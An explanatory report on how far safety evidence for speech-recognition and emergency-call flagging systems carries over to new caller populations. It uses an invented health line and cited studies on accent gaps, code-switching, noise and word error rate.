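# How far safety evidence from one deployment population carries over to another

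## What a safety claim assumes about the people tested

Safety evidence for an AI system comes from testing it on particular people, in particular languages and conditions. Other people often use the system later. A hospital buys software that another hospital tried out, or a company opens its product in a new country, and somebody has to decide whether the old results still hold. Medicine and the social sciences have dealt with this problem for decades. In AI, speech systems are useful for studying it because researchers have tested the same systems on speakers of many accents, dialects and languages and measured how often the systems transcribe each group's words wrongly.

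### A health line in two cities

In this invented case, people can call a telephone health line at any hour and describe a medical problem. Software transcribes each caller's words and flags the calls that look like emergencies. A nurse calls flagged callers back at once and the others in turn, sometimes hours later. The operator tested the software in city A, where nearly every caller speaks one language throughout. The test went well, and the operator now plans to open the line in city B, where many more callers mix two languages within a conversation, a sentence or even a word, which linguists call code-switching.

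*A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023) tested software that transcribed recorded calls to Copenhagen's medical helpline and classified the transcripts as stroke or non-stroke. On 344,030 calls from 2021, the software caught 63.0% of the strokes, while the human call-takers caught 52.7%. The researchers had no data on the callers' accent, dialect or language, so the study can't show whether the software's detection rate differed between groups of speakers.

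Suppose the operator of the invented line announces that its software is safe. That is too vague to test. A safety claim is a statement that a named harm stays below a stated rate for a stated system, use and population. For city A it might have these parts:

- **System:** the current version of the transcription and flagging software, with the settings from the test.
- **Use:** deciding which callers a nurse rings back at once.
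- **Population:** adults who call the line in city A, in the languages they speak there and on the phones they own.
- **Harm:** a caller describes an emergency and the software does not flag the call.
- **Rate:** fewer than 5 in every 100 emergency calls.

"The system is safe" omits all five, but a listener can usually work out the system and the use from the contract, and can ask about the harm and the rate. The population is easier to miss. The operator learned that the system is safe from callers in city A, but the sentence doesn't mention them, so a health official in city B will naturally take it to cover city B. Here, the tested population is city A's callers and their conditions, and the new population is city B's callers and theirs.

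A safety claim should also state the denominator of its rate. If one call in 100 is an emergency, a system that misses 5% of emergencies misses 5 in every 10,000 calls, and its operator could truthfully advertise that 99.95% of calls pass without a missed emergency. The claim should name the harm for a similar reason. *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), an account of automated phone systems in South Yorkshire surgeries by the patients' body Healthwatch Doncaster, describes a woman in serious pain whom the system could not understand. It told her to go to A&E and she hung up, but the surgery's figures include the call as answered.

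### How a voice system turns speech into a decision

In a chained voice system, one of the two main forms, a speech recogniser converts sound into text, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language) processes the text to determine what the system does next. If the system replies aloud, a third component turns the reply into speech. According to OpenAI's *Voice agents*, developers choose this form when they want to inspect or change the text between stages. The Copenhagen software is also chained, but it uses a small text classifier in place of the language model. The later stages depend on the transcript, so they never receive a word that the recogniser drops.

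A direct-audio system processes speech without a separate recogniser. One part of the model converts the sound into lists of numbers, which the language model takes in as it would text. In principle, it can use what a transcript loses, such as slurring, breathlessness or a frightened tone. OpenAI also sells a hybrid in which one model handles the live conversation and passes the reasoning to a separate model.

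It is an open question how much direct-audio models gain over chained systems. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines the "acoustic surplus" of a task as the information the audio holds about the right answer, minus the information the transcript holds. Where the surplus is near zero, a direct-audio model and a chained system built on the same language model should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. To test this, Billa compared each direct-audio model with a chained system that paired the speech recogniser Whisper with the same language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its chained counterpart. When both misjudged the topic of a news item, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged more from its counterpart. On recognising emotion, where tone of voice should help, all three direct-audio models with public weights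 scored below the chained systems. These models are small and old, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems, but they are a reason not to assume that a model uses the caller's voice just because it receives it.

If the health line uses a chained system, a reviewer in city B can check the transcript to see whether the speech recogniser lost the word for "chest" when the caller changed language. A direct-audio system may leave only the decision to review.

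### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate (WER). A person writes down what the speaker said, and a program lines this reference up with the recogniser's output. It counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words, adds them together and divides by the number of words spoken:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

If a caller says "my father fell down and he cannot move his arm" and the recogniser returns "my father fell and he can move his left arm", it has deleted "down", substituted "can" for "cannot" and inserted "left". Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 30%. Because insertions count as errors, a bad enough transcript can have a WER above 100%.

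A performance gap is the difference between two groups' rates in percentage points, so word error rates (WER) of 30% for one group and 10% for another give a gap of 20 points. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found average gaps of 9 to 26 points between standard English accents and the worst-served accent in each of their datasets.

In the ten-word example, two of the errors are harmless and the third removes the symptom, yet WER counts all three equally. Calculating WER also requires human transcripts, which a health service may be unable to make. Data-protection rules prevented Wenstrup and colleagues from transcribing helpline calls by hand, so they could not measure their recogniser's WER. They chose between recognisers by how well the whole system identified strokes with each one.

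### External validity and two kinds of shift

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people and settings other than those studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a classic description by the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell, in which external validity concerns whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. On the health line, the persons are the callers, the setting includes their phones and the nurses' routine, the treatment is the software version, and the outcome is a missed emergency. If any of these changes, the old result may no longer hold. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that European law and American standards guidance both call for evidence about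 the people a system is meant for.

Even careful internal testing cannot show whether a result carries over to another population. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, built a stroke detector from calls to the emergency centre in Bergen, Norway. They trained it on two thirds of the cases, tested it on the remaining third, and rotated the groups until every case had been used for testing. It caught 81.0% of strokes. Every call came from that centre, and the researchers state that this is internal validation.

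Mukundan and colleagues name two ways in which the link between test and use can fail: the inputs change, or the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. A simple sum separates them. Divide emergency calls into kinds, for instance by the caller's age or language. The overall miss rate is then

overall miss rate = sum over all kinds of (share of calls of that kind × miss rate on that kind)

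In covariate shift, the shares of different kinds of calls change, but the miss rate for each kind stays the same. Suppose 5% of emergency callers in city A and 40% in city B mix languages, and the software misses the same fraction of mixed-language emergencies in both cities. The overall miss rate in city B will differ, but the operator can calculate it from city A's test results and city B's shares, provided the test included enough mixed-language calls to estimate their miss rate.

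Conditional shift, in which the miss rate changes for what the records list as the same kind of call, is worse because reweighting city A's results can't reveal it. For example, city A's few mixed-language callers might switch languages between sentences, while city B's switch mid-sentence and use their home language for symptoms. Both sets of calls are labeled "mixed-language", but the software fails far more often on one than on the other. Whether a shift counts as conditional or covariate depends partly on what the records include. If the operator had recorded where in the sentence callers switch, part of the conditional shift would have been a covariate shift that it could calculate.

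The Copenhagen figures show that a detection rate can depend both on the ages of the people tested and on other differences between them. The software caught 66.3% of strokes in patients aged 65 or over and 54.1% in younger patients, and about 73% of the strokes in the test were in the older group. In a town where strokes were split evenly between the two groups, the same software would catch about 60% if age were the only thing that mattered. The researchers had also set aside 231,009 calls from the same line and year because the call-takers had given them no diagnostic category. Of the strokes among those calls, 84% were in the older group, so age alone would predict that the software caught about 64%. It caught 48.3%, so something other than age also differed between the two sets of calls.

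### How two populations can differ

Accent is the most studied difference between speakers, but a speaker's health also matters, and an emergency can itself alter the voice. Of 1,164 stroke patients in Iversen and colleagues' Bergen records, 56% had slurred speech or trouble producing or understanding language. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a woman with fragmented speech after a stroke, whom her doctor's automated receptionist could not understand. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for sorting emergency calls in the Caribbean, allows for callers in crisis who may shift towards the local forms of speech furthest from the standard language. The speech recogniser tends to fail on these forms, and the design uses that failure, together with signs of stress in the voice, to help decide who needs attention first. A test on calm volunteers would miss this effect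 of crisis on recognition.

**Which languages they use.** A product's list of supported languages is little help in predicting how it will handle City B's mixed speech, since a recogniser can handle two languages separately and still make errors where a caller switches between them. Names matter too. In South Yorkshire, Healthwatch Doncaster found that callers with strong local accents and those with names uncommon in English were the most likely to have to spell out words.

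**Equipment and noise.** The woman in The Next Web's report could hold the handset with only one hand and needed speakerphone, which the system asked her not to use. Background noise can also change which of two products performs better, so a comparison in a quiet room can lead an operator to buy the wrong one for a noisy street. In one of Billa's tasks, judging whether a spoken review was positive, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat a chained system by 2.0 points on clean recordings. When other voices babbled as loudly as the speaker, it scored 5.6 points lower than the chained system. The speech was synthetic, so the gaps may differ on real telephone calls.

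People who call a phone line about rashes and repeat prescriptions use different words from people who call one about collapses. Test sets also often leave out some kinds of request. Iversen and colleagues excluded patients under 18 and calls about pregnancy, childbirth, gynaecology and psychiatry, on the advice of an ethics committee. Their results therefore provide no information about those callers, even in Bergen.

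**How common the harm is.** In Wenstrup and colleagues' training data, strokes made up 2.5% of calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and 0.25% of calls to the medical helpline. Such a difference changes how likely an alert is to be right. In the Bergen test set, which the researchers had built to include many strokes, 23% of patients had one, and a little over half of the software's alerts were right. If strokes were 2.5% of calls and the software flagged the same proportions of stroke and non-stroke calls, about one alert in eleven would be right, and nurses would have many more false alarms to deal with for each true one.

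The benefit of software that flags emergency calls depends on what staff do with its alerts. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of such software on Copenhagen's emergency line. Across all the calls it processed, the software caught 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. When the software raised an alert, the trial randomised whether the dispatcher saw it. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers had planned the trial around a 10-point difference, so they could have missed a gain of two or three points. Even so, the software's higher detection rate did not clearly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests.

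Staff also affect the software's input. In Wenstrup and colleagues' study, the word that pointed most strongly to stroke was "ambulance". The helpline seldom sends ambulances, and the researchers suspect that the word often came up in calls where the call-taker had already recognised the stroke. City B's health line has no call-taker at that stage, so a detector trained on such conversations would lose one of its best clues there.

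These differences usually occur together. Healthwatch Doncaster found one surgery that was doing well with an automated phone system and another that had switched its system off after patients began queueing at the door before eight in the morning. A Sheffield surgery had also stopped using its system, while a Barnsley surgery had kept one that had trouble with the local accent. The surgeries had chosen different settings, including how many times a caller must ask before reaching a person. Those that did well had assigned someone to read the output and get mistakes corrected. Healthwatch attributes much of the difference in results to that work. It may be right, but its evidence comes from conversations and complaints, and the surgeries also differed in their patients and staffing.

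### The order of work

Before examining the software, the operator of the invented line should therefore describe who will call in city B, in which languages, on what equipment and about what, and compare that description with the people and conditions in city A's test. Next it should check that its measure reflects the harm, since a good WER can hide missed emergencies, and that the software still responds safely across languages and voices. It needs these checks before it can separate the old results that carry over from those that do not, and calculate how much weight to give the ones that do. It should then test whatever remains uncertain with callers from city B. Finally, it should write a new safety claim that names city B's population and the changes that would invalidate the claim, such as a software update or a new group of callers.

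## Comparing the speakers: accents and dialects

Before relying on city A's test, the health line's operator has to find out how city B's callers speak and whether anyone has tested the software on people who speak that way. An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary. Everyone has an accent, including the Americans whose speech dominates the usual tests.

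Speech recognisers work less well for some groups than for others. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), by Koenecke and colleagues, found that recognisers made more errors on Black speakers in the United States than on white ones. Some developers now test for this. OpenAI, for example, included recordings of African American speakers in its tests of Whisper, a recogniser released in 2022. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) examined products from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM and still found errors linked to how African American and Mexican American speakers pronounce vowels.

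If newer software closed such gaps by itself, the operator could buy a recent system and worry less about who took part in the old test.

### Whether the gaps close over time

Metzger and colleagues checked this on 16 recognisers that eight organisations, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA, released between October 2021 and November 2025. They considered 39 collections of accented English and kept four. Most of the others lacked accent labels, had no standard-accent speakers for comparison or contained too many unintelligible recordings. None of the developers had used the four in their own tests, so it is unlikely that anyone had tuned a system to them:

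- The Speech Accent Archive, in which people with many different first languages read the same short paragraph.
- L2-ARCTIC, in which 24 people with six first languages read sentences aloud. Most of them also describe a picture story in their own words.
- OpenSLR83, in which volunteers from regions of Britain and Ireland read sentences.
- ALLSSTAR, in which people at an American university read from *The Little Prince*, a declaration of human rights and two lists of short sentences from a hearing test.

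The researchers used eight datasets, counting the read and unscripted parts of L2-ARCTIC separately, as well as each of the four texts in ALLSSTAR. In each dataset, they compared the accent that had the highest average word error rate with a standard accent, which was southern British English in OpenSLR83 and Mainstream US English in the rest. The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers of English reading *The Little Prince*.

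The correlation between the systems' rank by release date and their rank by gap size shows whether the gap shrank over time. A value of -1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before. The gap shrank clearly in two datasets, OpenSLR83 (-0.75) and the read part of L2-ARCTIC (-0.60). But the system that did best on Vietnamese English in L2-ARCTIC still had a gap of 10 points. In OpenSLR83, the gap widened again with the latest releases, and for the newest system it returned to the four-year average of about 9 points.

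In the other six datasets, the researchers found no statistically significant decline. But with only 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so they could have missed a slow improvement. The data do rule out a steady, rapid closing of the gap that a buyer could count on.

The path was uneven because newer systems were sometimes much worse than older ones. Metzger and colleagues measured this with a mean degradation:

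mean degradation = average of (newer system's WER − older system's WER), over all pairs in which the newer system did worse

On one of the hearing-test lists, the mean degradation was 2.7 points for Mainstream US English and 14.1 points for speakers whose first language is Nkore, a Ugandan language. The worst-served accent had the larger mean degradation in all eight datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in six. The largest single degradation was between OpenAI's Whisper Large v2 and Meta's MMS, which came out about five months later and had a word error rate 65 points higher on Nkore English.

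Some of the regressions involve well-regarded systems. NVIDIA's Canary, from July 2025, had a word error rate (WER) of about 5% on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers. On one list of sentences read by Nkore speakers, its WER was 6.7 points higher than that of the first large Whisper model, which was almost three years older. Whisper correctly transcribed "the salt shaker is empty". Canary produced "the sword sheikah is empty", with two errors in five words, or a WER of 40%.

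The developers' own tests help explain why nobody caught such failures before release. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English speech datasets in the technical reports for these systems. Only 12 used a dataset that took accent diversity into account, and none of those 12 were in the reports for MMS. Every developer tested on mainstream US English, often as both read speech and conversation. A developer who adds a thousand languages to a recogniser will therefore notice if it gets worse at American English, but may miss the same decline in Ugandan English.

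There are several reasons not to apply these figures directly to a product. They compare a standard accent with the worst-served accent, so the gap for a typical accent is smaller. Picking the accent with the highest average WER also favours accents on which one or two systems failed badly, which inflates the mean degradation. The groups are small too. ALLSSTAR has 102 non-native speakers from 21 language backgrounds, about five for each, so a result for Nkore English could depend heavily on a few people's voices. For unscripted speech in L2-ARCTIC, the only standard-accent recording came from one of the researchers.

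The two systems also come from different developers. Meta did not build MMS as a replacement for Whisper, so the 65-point drop doesn't show what happens when a company updates its own product. It is relevant to a health service that replaces one supplier's system with a newer one from another supplier, because the service can infer very little from the system being newer about how well it will work for callers.

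### Newer systems and everyday speech

Most of those recordings were of people reading aloud. In *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on spontaneous speech from YouTube, with ten hours for each of six English accents. They left out videos longer than an hour so that a few speakers would not dominate. The table gives the WER, in per cent, for five of their 15 systems and the lowest WER among all 15.

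| System | Chinese | Indian | Japanese | Filipino | Scottish | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (Alibaba) | 13.0 | 7.2 | 15.7 | 11.7 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| Whisper Large v3 (OpenAI) | 17.3 | 7.9 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| Chirp 3 (Google) | 16.8 | 8.1 | 18.7 | 12.0 | 31.3 | 16.6 |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 17.4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 28.2 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe (OpenAI) | 66.1 | 17.1 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 43.6 | 35.9 |
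| Lowest of all 15 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 15.3 | 10.8 | 23.7 | 12.4 |

Comparing the columns is risky because the videos differ in noise, microphones and topics as well as in accent, and the Scottish ones may simply have been harder to hear. The test also has no speakers with a standard American or British accent, so it cannot measure the gap that Metzger and colleagues measured.

Comparing the rows within a column is safer, because every system received the same audio. Azure does slightly better than Whisper on Filipino English, but its WER on Indian English is four times Whisper's. Poor recordings can't account for that, since 12 of the other 14 systems had a WER below 12% on the same clips. An operator that had compared the two products only on Filipino callers would have had no warning of the gap on Indian callers, even though both groups speak English.

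Public rankings are slowly adding accents. *ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Open ASR Leaderboard compared 86 systems on 12 datasets by March 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts the ranking, describes a further set of recordings with American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents in *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). It keeps these recordings private so that developers cannot tune their systems to them. Bezzam announced two more accents in November 2026 in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*.

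The leaderboard reports these results in a way that makes them less useful to an assessor. The default average leaves out the private recordings. Users who include them see one average for American accents and one for all the others, but no score for any single accent. Hugging Face withholds those scores to stop developers from targeting one accent to climb the ranking. That is reasonable for a competition, but a hospital with many Indian callers would want the score for Indian accents. In the May 2026 version, six datasets had non-American accents, and two of those were Indian. If a system's WER on Indian English rose by 12 points, its non-American average would rise by only 4, and an improvement on British English could cancel that rise.

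### How an accent leads to errors

A speech recogniser learns from transcribed recordings which sounds usually go with which words, and which words tend to follow one another. It has trouble matching sounds to words when a speaker's pronunciation is rare in those recordings, and it may also have trouble with word order and vocabulary when the speaker uses a dialect.

Vowels are a common source of speech recognition errors. Many Americans pronounce "caught" and "cot" the same way, while others use two different vowels. In a sample of 200 errors, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* reports several cases in which an African American or Mexican American speaker pronounced the vowels differently, and the software wrote "cot" for "caught" or "tot" for "taught". The counts are small, about half a dozen for "caught" in each group, but the researchers also analyzed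 the audio and found the acoustic pattern they expected in about 85% of the errors they had attributed to pronunciation. Google's software was especially prone to errors on the vowel in "caught", and IBM's on vowels before sounds such as "n" and "m". Amazon's made the fewest errors of this kind.

Speakers of African American English also often shorten a group of consonants at the end of a word, so that "cold" sounds like "coal", or pronounce "-ing" as "-in". This can turn one word into another that differs by a single sound. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) counted how often a recogniser made this kind of error. When the recogniser worked without a language model to estimate which words were likely in context, 1,006 of its 12,734 wrong transcriptions of the target words, or 7.9%, were words that differed by a single sound. A list of easily confused word pairs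 would therefore have predicted only a small share of these errors.

Second-language speakers bring sounds from their first language into English. *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation* (2023) traced a recogniser's errors to individual sounds by listing which ones it substituted, inserted or dropped. When a speaker's version of a sound was rare in the training data, the recogniser typically misidentified it. People with the same first language tended to trigger the same errors, and the errors partly matched a human annotator's judgements of the speakers.

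The system can misunderstand dialect grammar even when the speech recogniser gets every word right. In Irish English, "I'm after taking the tablets" means the speaker has just taken them. A language model trained on little Irish English could interpret the sentence as a request for tablets. Recognisers also favour familiar word sequences, so they may replace an unusual dialect phrase with a standard one that means something else.

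For some dialects, part of the measured error comes from differences in spelling. Several Chinese dialects have no single written standard, and annotators often spell dialect words by their sound. Tu and colleagues warn that two systems can therefore write the same words in different but reasonable ways, though the score counts at least one of them as wrong. A high error rate on such a dialect needs to be checked by someone who speaks it.

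More training data does not necessarily solve these problems, because the added data may have the same mix of accents. Common Voice, a large collection of volunteers' recordings, includes many accents of English, but Mainstream US English is by far the most common. FLEURS covers 102 languages, each recorded by native speakers, but its English appears to be mainly American. Metzger and colleagues argue that a collection can grow in hours and in languages without representing accents any better. Their results on OpenSLR83 and L2-ARCTIC suggest that this is too pessimistic as a general rule, since gaps there shrank for a time, but the improvement was neither reliable nor the same for every accent.

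*Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) examines the lists of numbers that four recognisers use to represent speech internally. It averages these numbers over native English speakers and measures how far each non-native recording lies from that average. The distance tended to grow with the difference between the speaker's first language and English, and in the Whisper models greater distance went along with more errors. Canary's representations also separated the groups, but the link with errors was weaker. A model can therefore represent accented speech differently without necessarily making more errors on it, so the operator still has to measure the errors directly.

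### How an average hides a small group

Suppose that speakers of a regional dialect account for 3% of the words that callers say to the health line in city B. The recogniser has a WER of 40% on their speech and 8% on everyone else's. The overall WER is

0.97 × 8% + 0.03 × 40% = 9.0%

which is hardly different from the 8% that most callers get. Now the supplier delivers a new version. It is slightly better for the majority, at 7%, and much worse for the dialect speakers, at 60%:

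0.97 × 7% + 0.03 × 60% = 8.6%

The supplier can truthfully say that the recogniser has improved on average, but it now gets three words in five wrong for people for whom it was already unreliable.

An average over a real test set can also hide a large rise in errors for a small group of speakers. VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament, has about 1,800 transcribed hours in many languages, of which 29 (1.6%) are English with various European accents. If a system's word error rate rose by 30 points on those 29 hours and stayed the same on the rest, its rate for the whole collection would rise by about half a point. OpenAI tested Whisper on the English recordings separately, so a 30-point rise would have shown up. Meta tested MMS on the whole collection, so the same rise could have been missed.

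Reporting results by group avoids this problem only if the groups are well chosen. A supplier could report one figure for "non-native speakers" in which good results for native speakers of German hide a bad result for native speakers of Vietnamese. The assessor therefore has to decide, before reading the figures, which differences between speakers matter.

### Describing the callers in city B

Nationality and first language are the easiest to ask about, and they carry some information. Cheng and colleagues scored each first language's distance from English on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (unrelated). In five of six collections of recordings, error rates generally rose with distance, although the relationship was often weak. Across all comparisons, distance accounted for 1% to 56% of the variation in error rates between language groups.

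In the sixth collection, Fair-Speech, the relationship ran the other way. All its speakers lived in the United States at the time, and many of those with another first language may have sounded much like other Americans. Cheng and colleagues asked four listeners to judge whether speakers were native. The listeners were right 58.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and only two of them did clearly better than chance. Four listeners is a small sample, but the result shows that a database label can mark a difference people can barely hear. The result also calls for caution in city B, because Cheng and colleagues left multilingual speakers out of the analysis, and people who grew up with two languages are the callers the operator needs to understand.

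In GigaSpeechBench, the Scottish recordings had the highest WER for 12 of the 15 systems. Distance from English would not predict this, since most Scottish speakers have English as their first language. Some of the high WER may be due to the recordings, but the result is a good reason not to assume that only immigrants need testing.

The name of a language can be misleading because error rates can differ widely between its dialects. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus had a word error rate of 13.8% on speech from Syria and 51.3% on speech from Morocco, though a supplier could list both as "Arabic". Tu and colleagues found a similar spread in Chinese, where the best system had a character error rate of 6.1% on Yue, the dialect group that includes Cantonese, and 43.2% on Gan.

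It is better to describe callers by the features that cause errors. For city B, the operator could record:

- which vowels and consonants callers pronounce differently from the people in city A's test
- when they learned the language, and how often they use it
- which words and sentence patterns they use for symptoms, times and medicines
- how old they are, since the lowest WER that Tu and colleagues found on English speech was 17.9% for children and 13.5% for older adults.

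The operator can collect a small sample of recordings with the speakers' consent, have someone who knows the local speech transcribe them, and run them through the recogniser. Listing the errors sound by sound, as in the 2023 work on second-language English, shows which pronunciations the software handles badly. The operator can then group speakers by the errors they trigger and check whether the groups match a label it already records, such as first language or district. If they do, that label is good enough for most purposes. If people with the same label fall into different groups, relying on it would miss a difference that would make the old results misleading.

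With this description, the operator can search for existing results. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), for example, tests recognisers on African-accented English from several countries and fields of work. Its results would suit a city with many Nigerian or Kenyan callers better than a global average would. The operator should also ask the supplier for the WER for each group, the number of speakers it was measured on and the exact software version. The number of speakers matters because ten hours of speech from three people is little evidence of how well the system recognises a whole community. If the supplier has only an average, the operator should treat the smaller groups in city B as untested, however good the average is.

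## Comparing the conditions: mixed languages, noise and equipment

A caller's accent changes little between calls, but the languages spoken, background noise and equipment can vary. A woman in city B might call the health line from a quiet bedroom on Monday, speaking one language, and from a bus on Friday, using speakerphone and mixing two languages. City A's results cover only the conditions in which its own callers rang, so the operator also has to compare calling conditions in the two cities.

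### What a recogniser does when a caller changes language

Speech recognisers are biased towards familiar word sequences, so when a caller switches languages, the recogniser may replace the new word with a similar-sounding one from the language the caller has just left. Ugan, Pham and Waibel (2025), in *Adapting Language Balance in Code-Switching Speech*, call this context bias and suggest that it persists because switches are rare even where training data is plentiful. They weighted errors at the switch more heavily during training, and their models then substituted fewer words in Arabic and Chinese speech mixed with English.

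Some speech recognisers drop the foreign words. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) describes a Swahili speaker who says "plaster work" three times in English while talking about a building job. Omnilingual, a recogniser that covers more than 1,600 languages, left the phrase out each time and returned only Swahili. A nurse reading such a transcript might see no sign that the caller had used any English.

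Whisper can also fail by translating speech instead of transcribing it. In *CoSE-E*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran it on mixed-language speech without setting a language, and it picked one language and translated the rest into English. A translation may keep the meaning, but it produces a very high WER (61.5% on German mixed with English).

The same study isolates the effect of switching better than most, because each request exists in a mixed version and in single-language versions. Synthetic voices speak requests to company help desks, mixing English with Spanish, French, Canadian French, German or Mandarin. Excluding Whisper, switching raised the WER by a statistically significant amount in 39 of 62 comparisons. The increase was about 2 to 5 points for the three strongest systems and reached 7 to 10 points for two weaker ones on the harder language pairs. The WER changed little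 for Mandarin, perhaps because its sentences had about three switches each, while the others had five to seven. In French, each extra switch raised the odds of an error for six of seven systems, but the number of switches seldom mattered in the other pairs.

These voices don't hesitate, and there is no noise or telephone line, so real callers will probably fare worse. Gupta and colleagues also set the language on each system for the single-language versions but not for the mixed ones, which may explain part of the measured drop in performance. That part would affect City B's callers too, because no single language setting is correct for a mixed call.

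Natural mixed speech gives far higher error rates. Ashungafac and colleagues collected 61 hours of it from YouTube and podcasts, in 16 African languages and varieties, and tested five systems on 12 of them. The best, Sahara V2.5, had an average WER of 35.9%. On Swahili, the five systems' WERs ranged from 34.1% to 43.3%, even though the researchers had told each system the main language of every clip. The Swahili speakers switched languages about ten times per clip, or roughly once every two seconds. The researchers work for Intron Health, which makes the Sahara systems, so their ranking deserves some caution. There is no single-language version of the same conversations to compare against, so it is unclear how much of the Swahili error rate comes from switching.

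As with the Chinese dialects, some of the measured error is only a matter of spelling, and someone who reads both languages has to check it. If a recogniser writes "Yale University" in Amharic script where the human transcriber used Latin letters, the score counts two errors. *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) found that the differences between five commercial products looked about three times as large under WER as under a measure of similarity in meaning, because WER penalised valid spellings in the other script. For the same reason, *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant that helps people remember things, treats its own WER on mixed Hindi and English as only an upper limit.

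A supplier may respond by offering a version trained on mixed speech. *Adding Robust Code-Switching Capabilities to High Performance Multilingual ASR* (2026) warns that developers usually check such versions on single-language recordings from the same kinds of speakers and settings as the training data. The operator would have to check that the new version hasn't become worse for city B's single-language callers.

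### Noise, distance and the telephone line

A speech recogniser can often separate a speaker's voice from music, but it has more trouble with background voices because they are speech too. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports a four- to fivefold gap in errors between the two kinds of background, so an average over both would understate the errors in a crowded waiting room.

Noise can cause wrong or missing words. In *REMORA*'s tests, the recogniser kept producing words as the noise grew, but more of them were wrong. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, found mostly missing words when a distant microphone recorded a speaker while several other people talked. WERs ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%. Google's Gemini returned nothing within 30 seconds on 67 of 100 clips, and its WER on the remaining 33 was 40.3%. For a health line, an empty transcript may be safer than one full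 of wrong words, because staff can spot the empty one and ring back, while the other looks like an ordinary call.

A distant microphone also picks up the voice's echoes from the walls, which smear each sound into the next. A room's reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. In the *REMORA* tests, a short reverberation time of 0.35 seconds gave a WER of 10.0%, close to the 9.3% measured with noise 10 decibels quieter than the voice. In *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), the 25 echoing recordings that Whisper transcribed worst all had a WER above 50%. Most came from rooms with a reverberation time above 0.8 seconds, where the direct voice carried less than a third of the energy of its echoes. A caller who puts the phone on a table in a tiled stairwell could face similar conditions.

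A telephone line removes more of the sound. A traditional call carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which cuts much of the hiss that separates "s" from "f", and mobile networks also compress the sound. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, a 2026 study at the British bank NatWest, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues recorded 90 people asking questions about their spending and then altered the recordings to imitate other conditions. The table gives the average WER across the systems they tested.

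| Condition | WER (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean recording | 6.0 |
| Room echo | 9.8 |
| Added noise | 11.8 |
| Telephone bandwidth and compression | 12.9 |
| Competing voices | 20.0 |
| Device effects, compression and a quieter voice combined | 28.6 |

The speakers and their words are the same in every row, so the differences come from the sound alone. The telephone condition more than doubled the WER. Models that the bank had trained further on telephone-style recordings lost less accuracy in that condition, which suggests that part of the problem is what a recogniser was trained on. City A's test used real phone calls, so its results already include the effect of a telephone line. The operator still needs to know whether city B's callers use older handsets, weaker connections or speakerphone more often.

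### Reading aloud and talking

Many public test sets consist of people reading sentences aloud, so they contain few of the pauses, restarts and fillers such as "um" that occur when a person describes a pain. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites earlier studies reporting that fillers make up 5% to 10% of spontaneous speech, that Whisper transcribes only 56% of such disfluent words correctly, and that second-language learners use fillers more than twice as often as native speakers. If city B has more second-language callers than city A, the operator should therefore expect more hesitation as well as different accents.

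Tu and colleagues ran some of the same systems on read speech and on spontaneous speech from YouTube. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had a word error rate of 2.9% on read Indonesian in one collection and 3.9% in another, but 22.9% on spontaneous Indonesian. On Malay the rate rose from 3.9% to 38.5%. On Vietnamese it rose less, from 8.6% in the harder of the two read collections to 10.5%. The videos also differ from the read sentences in noise and subject, so speaking style doesn't explain the whole rise. The rise varies so much between languages that an assessor can't correct a read-speech result by adding a fixed amount.

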